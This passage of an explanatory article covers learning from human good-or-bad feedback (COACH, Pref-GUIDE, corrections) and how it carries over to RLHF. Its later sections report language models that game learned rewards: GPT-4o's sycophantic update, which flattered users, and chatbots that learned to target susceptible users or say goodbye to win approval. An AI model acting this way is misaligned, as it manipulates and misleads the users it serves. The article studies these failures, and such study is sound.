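The model ranks the detour above going forward, although the trainer's feedback always favoured going forward by 0.9. This is because most of the feedback for going forward came late, when the robot was already performing well and received little praise. An agent that kept training on this model after the trainer left would learn to take the detour. COACH would avoid this because it uses each signal once, under the policy the trainer was judging.

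### Pref-GUIDE: comparing scores from the same few seconds

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) tried to make the learned model less sensitive to such changes, using only the existing scores from GUIDE's 50 trainers. They found that the same trainer often scored near-identical behaviour very differently at different times. They attribute this to rising expectations, although lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

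Their method keeps the order of scores given close together and ignores the rest:

1. It takes ten consecutive short clips, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs.
2. In each pair, it marks the clip with the higher score as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, it marks the pair as a tie.
3. It trains a network to give each clip a reward r, so that the probability of preferring clip A to clip B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

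If a trainer's standards rise over ten minutes, the trainer still judges two clips from the same five seconds by nearly the same standard. In the example, going forward would rank above the detour in both periods. The correction is only partial, because the two clips in a pair usually show different situations. And if an agent only wanders early on and only heads for the target later, no pair compares the two behaviours.

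A second version, called Voting, combines the trainers. Each of the 50 networks compares pairs of clips from the other trainers' sessions, and a new network learns from the averaged votes. If 51 people each independently picked the better clip 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Voting can't remove an error that most people share, such as a habit of praising too much.

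Ji and Chen continued training GUIDE's saved agents without human input, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. With the 15 trainers who had the best cognitive scores, the single-trainer version beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure task. The voting version did best throughout, and in both mazes it beat a detailed, expert-written reward. Removing either the five-second windows or the ties made the single-trainer version worse. Ji and Chen compared their method with GUIDE and DDPG but not with Deep TAMER or COACH.

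Voting suits tasks in which everyone wants the same thing, such as finding the treasure. It would be of little use for teaching a robot one person's preference, because other people's feedback wouldn't reflect it.

### What is lost when a model takes over

A learned model of the trainer's feedback saves a lot of human effort. In Pref-GUIDE's mazes, a model learned from ten minutes of feedback trained the agent for another 50 minutes, whereas a COACH agent would have stopped learning as soon as the trainer left. But the model has to treat feedback as a fixed target, and MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual-dog experiment suggests that feedback changes.

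A model of the advantage would be a sound reward if all the feedback came from a period when the agent's policy hardly changed. The advantage equals, on average, the task reward plus γV(next state) − V(state). In the discounted sum over a run, the value added at one step is subtracted at the next, which leaves the total discounted task reward minus the value of the starting state. The agent's actions cannot change that starting value, so the behaviour that maximises the sum is also the best behaviour for the task.

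The problem comes from mixing feedback on different policies, as in the detour example. A designer could fit the model only to recent feedback, but the trainer may have almost stopped giving feedback by then. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* raises the same concern about other methods. It leaves open whether using signals that depend on the learner's competence as rewards makes those methods less stable.

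GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE probably understate this problem, because their agents also learned from a task reward that did not change as the agents improved. A robot learning to follow a ball from praise alone would have no such reward to correct a bad model. For such tasks, it may be safer to let the agent stop learning when the trainer leaves and ask for more feedback when its behaviour gets worse.

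## What good-or-bad feedback can teach

A careful trainer makes fewer mistakes, but some tasks are hard to teach with "good" and "bad" however careful the trainer is. The behaviours that people taught the TurtleBot and the Minecraft agent suggest five conditions under which such simple feedback should be enough:

- The agent has few actions to choose from (five on the TurtleBot, three in Minecraft).
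- The trainer can see what the agent is doing.
- An action has visible consequences before the agent has done much else.
- The trainer can recognise good behaviour.
- The agent tries the right action often enough for the trainer to praise it.

This list is inferred from the tasks that worked, because neither team removed the conditions one at a time to see which matter.

The last condition is the easiest to quantify. Suppose an agent picks one of k actions at random on each try, and only one is right. Each try succeeds with probability 1/k, so the agent needs k tries on average to find the right action, which is three for the Minecraft agent and five for the TurtleBot. If the agent drops each action that the trainer criticises, the average falls to (k + 1)/2, which is two tries for the Minecraft agent and three for the TurtleBot.

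Now suppose the task needs a particular sequence of ten actions, and the trainer can only judge the finished sequence. If the agent has three actions to choose from at each step, there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences, and it needs that many attempts on average to find the right one. At one action per second, that would take about a week. With five actions to choose from, there are almost ten million sequences, and finding the right one would take more than five weeks on average, even at the TurtleBot's 30 actions a second.

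If the trainer can judge every step, the same sequences take only about 10 × 3 = 30 or 10 × 5 = 50 tries, provided the agent remembers each correct step and can return to where it left off. A trainer can therefore teach a task with many steps if they can recognise partial progress. Rewarding improvement and lure training both rely on this.

### Patrolling a room

Patrolling the edge of a room is easy to judge step by step but awkward to write as a reward for being in certain places. Arumugam and colleagues argue that if a programmer rewarded the agent at each corner and penalised it for crossing the middle, it would learn to wait at one corner. They did not train such an agent, but a short calculation supports them. Suppose each step spent in a corner earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that stays there collects

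1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

In a room of 10 × 10 squares, adjacent corners are nine moves apart, so an agent that walks laps earns a reward of 1 only every ninth step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted reward is 1 + 0.99⁹ + 0.99¹⁸ + …, or about 11.6, and less if turning takes time.

The programmer could reward a corner only if it differs from the last one visited. But the reward would then depend on the agent's history, so the state would have to include the last corner visited.

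Rewarding moves is simpler than rewarding places. If each clockwise step along the wall earns 1 and everything else earns 0, waiting earns nothing and going back and forth earns at most half as much as continuing clockwise. An ordinary reward R(s, a, s′) can therefore describe the patrol, and the argument of Arumugam and colleagues applies only to rewards for places. The advantage of live feedback is that nobody has to find the right formula. A trainer who wants laps will naturally praise a step that continues the lap and criticise the agent for standing in a corner.

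### Complex missions

The room patrol doesn't require memory, because the agent can turn right when it reaches a corner and otherwise go forward. Patrolling between two objects is harder because, halfway between them, the correct direction depends on which object the agent visited last.

Wang included such a patrol among five "missions" in a simulated 5 × 5 grid containing a table, a chair, a charger and a fridge. Another mission was to go to the charger and then to the chair without running into the table. A program acted as the trainer. COACH and TAMER learned four simpler tasks, such as going directly to the table, but neither learned any of the five missions.

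To give both algorithms a chance, Wang added to the state a record of the order in which the agent had visited the objects. This probably did not help with the patrol. If the record contains only first visits, it stops changing once the agent has been to both objects. If it contains every visit, each lap takes the agent into states it has never seen. Even without repeat visits, four objects have 65 possible records, or up to 1,625 combinations with the 25 squares. An algorithm that learns each combination separately would need a great deal of feedback.

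Wang's own method describes tasks as logical formulas built from terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until". A lesson goes as follows:

1. The agent uses templates to list possible tasks, such as "eventually reach the table" or "always avoid the chair".
2. It takes an action that about half of the remaining candidates would recommend.
3. The trainer responds with "good" or "bad", and the agent gives a strike to every candidate that disagrees.
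4. At the end of the lesson, the agent keeps the candidate with the fewest strikes and can use it as a building block for the next task.

If each correct signal ruled out half of the candidates, seven would be enough to find one task among 100. For the patrol, people most often taught "go to the table", then "go to the fridge", then "go to the table and then the fridge", and finally the repeated version.

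The method learned all five missions in simulation. Wang then recruited 20 people online to divide missions into lessons and teach them. For every mission, more than 60% of participants taught a task that agreed with the intended one on at least 90% of the agent's actions. They did this even though 32.7% of their signals were wrong by Wang's standard. For COACH, random errors at that rate would shrink the average update by about 65%, so the trainer would need roughly eight times as many signals.

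Wang concludes that complex tasks can be hard to learn directly from feedback, but the successful lessons also used only "good" and "bad". The agent that succeeded already knew the map and the effects of its actions, had templates for possible tasks, and received its lessons in a useful order. COACH had none of these advantages, so the comparison shows how much prior knowledge and a good curriculum can add to simple feedback.

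Some of the wrong signals may also have been reasonable. In an earlier study, participants had to teach the agent to start at the fridge and stay there. When it started somewhere else, some participants praised it for moving towards the fridge, which misled the algorithm. These participants were rewarding improvement, but Wang's method treats feedback as a fixed label of right or wrong. The virtual-dog experiment had already contradicted that assumption.

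Wang's last step was to add language with a system called LING (Learning Interactively from Natural Guidance). LING translates a spoken command into a short list of candidate formulas, which the trainer's spoken feedback then narrows down. In an apartment living room, one participant taught Kuri, a small home robot, four missions in 35 minutes. She also gave it instructions, such as "Turn left, two more steps!", that she could not have given with a good-or-bad button. The trial had only one participant and no comparison session without language, so it cannot show how much the language helped.

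### Richer signals

Other kinds of feedback tell the agent more but usually ask more of the person.

| Signal | What the person does | What the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Judges recent behaviour | Whether to do it more or less often |
| Comparison of clips | Watches two clips and picks the better one | Which behaviour is preferable, but not what would be better still |
| Correction | Says which way to change the action | In which direction a better action lies |
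| Demonstration | Performs the task or controls the agent | Which action to take |

Demonstrations are the most informative per example, but the person has to be able to do the task and may need equipment to steer the robot. Corrections avoid this. The person only has to know, for example, that the robot should go further left, not the exact angle.

COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans is an unrelated method that shares COACH's acronym. According to *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), it uses a linear model to estimate the size of each correction from past ones, but the trainer has to keep supplying the direction. *CueLearner* trains a neural network to predict the corrections, so the network can replace the trainer in new situations. The agent proposes an action, the network adjusts it, and this repeats until the adjustments become small. The agent also learns from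 a task reward, so the corrections mainly help it find that reward sooner.

Corrections can lead an agent to the right action in fewer tries than good-or-bad feedback. Suppose the agent has to choose a direction within 5° of the right one. That range is 10° out of 360°, so an agent that guesses at random and hears only "good" or "bad" needs 36 tries on average to get its first success. If it hears "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" instead, each correction can halve the remaining range, so five or six are enough.

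Schiavi and colleagues tested this on a simulated billiards game and on a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Speeding up learning by the same amount took five times as many examples with good-or-bad labels as with corrections in billiards, and almost ten times as many in navigation. Chance alone does not explain these ratios, because the gap was larger in navigation even though random success was more likely there. The good-or-bad baseline accepted any direction within 20° in navigation, compared with 5° in billiards.

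In these comparisons, programs supplied the labels and the baseline trained a separate network on them, so the results do not measure how COACH would have done. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in less than 40 minutes, about one every five seconds. They used these to train a navigation policy that a real robot followed through obstacle courses. In simulated navigation, training took even fewer demonstrations (50 to 100, compared with 350 to 500 corrections), but in billiards demonstrations were no better than corrections.

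Corrections worked best for small changes. About 500 of them taught a trained policy to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time. They did not help when the robot entered a very different building that required large changes of direction.

Comparing clips suits behaviour that people can recognise but cannot perform or correct. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues proposed a method that first learns a reward from such comparisons and then maximises it. The method, which Arumugam and colleagues contrasted with Deep COACH, needed only hundreds or thousands of judgements. People also don't have to decide how much praise an action deserves, because they judge each clip against the other.

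### Learned rewards for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, uses the same two stages. As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes it, people first rank responses, often in pairs, and a reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed earlier model.

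A COACH trainer sees each new behaviour and can criticise it immediately. A reward model scores new behaviour using old judgements, so the language model may learn to produce responses that score well but people do not like. This happened during the development of the social chatbots described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But in a test with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9% and another barely changed. The developers then treated win rates above 65% as a warning.

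Reward models also go out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 chose the preferred response in 72.5% of pairs from the last batch it was trained on, but in only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. Retraining on the new data restored its accuracy. The developers attribute the decline to a shift in the data, so it does not show that people's standards had risen. A reward model therefore needs fresh human judgements as the chatbot and its conversations change. The chatbots also improved more when the developers trained them on conversations from the latest version than on older conversations.

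The two approaches also differ in who subtracts the baseline. In COACH, the trainer has to compare an action with the agent's usual behaviour. The CharacterFlywheel developers used a variant of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), in which the algorithm makes the comparison. GRPO generates several responses to the same prompt, scores them all and subtracts the group's average. Suppose a response scores 0.9. If the group averages 0.3, its advantage is +0.6, but once the group averages 0.9, its advantage is zero. The reward model's score can stay the same throughout. (In its usual form, GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so the updates do not shrink simply because the responses become more alike.)

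Subtracting the average score cancels any amount added to every score, so uniformly generous scoring doesn't affect the language model. But if people rate flattering responses higher than accurate ones, that preference remains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a reward model learns such a preference from people's judgements and the language model then amplifies it.

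### Training on users' approval

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a language model on a signal almost as simple as COACH's. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could put a heart on a response, and did so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They combined this prediction, at different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting chatbots on real users.

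| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the largest increase, the rate of hearts rose from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.28 in 1,000. The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye in every turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users often give a heart as they end a conversation. Some of those users may have liked the whole conversation, but their hearts were recorded only for the last message.

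The researchers also gave every response without a heart the opposite label, 0, so a lack of feedback counted against the response, unlike in COACH. Users rarely put a heart on the chatbot's refusals, so the reward model gave some valid refusals low scores. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update led GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This reward sometimes favoured agreeable responses, and the company believes the changes as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery)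 in check.

The thumbs data were probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. In an earlier explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee whose reaction appears in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky.

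The tests before release are the clearest evidence that approval had diverged from good behaviour. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The update did not meet two of the five conditions for simple feedback. Someone who receives flattering advice from a chatbot may not see its consequences for weeks, and may not know enough to recognise a bad answer when they rate it. They can tell immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but often not whether it is true or useful. The TurtleBot's trainer, by contrast, wanted the robot to reach the ball and could see whether it had.

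Ratings also come only from people who choose to give them. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes how this distorts the totals. Suppose a chatbot gets twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up. If people rate good and bad answers equally often, a third of its answers are good. If they are 4.7 times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, about 70% are good. The ratings alone cannot show which is true.

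A chatbot may also learn to treat some users differently. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Williams and colleagues that models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when those users' traits were visible. An average rating could hide this, because the chatbot might behave well with everyone else.

Researchers have begun to replace the single rating with more specific feedback. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses written comments to train a model to produce the kind of response that would receive a given comment, then prompts it for responses that would receive a positive one.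 Unlike a thumbs-down, a comment can explain what was wrong with an answer, but only if the person writing it noticed the fault.
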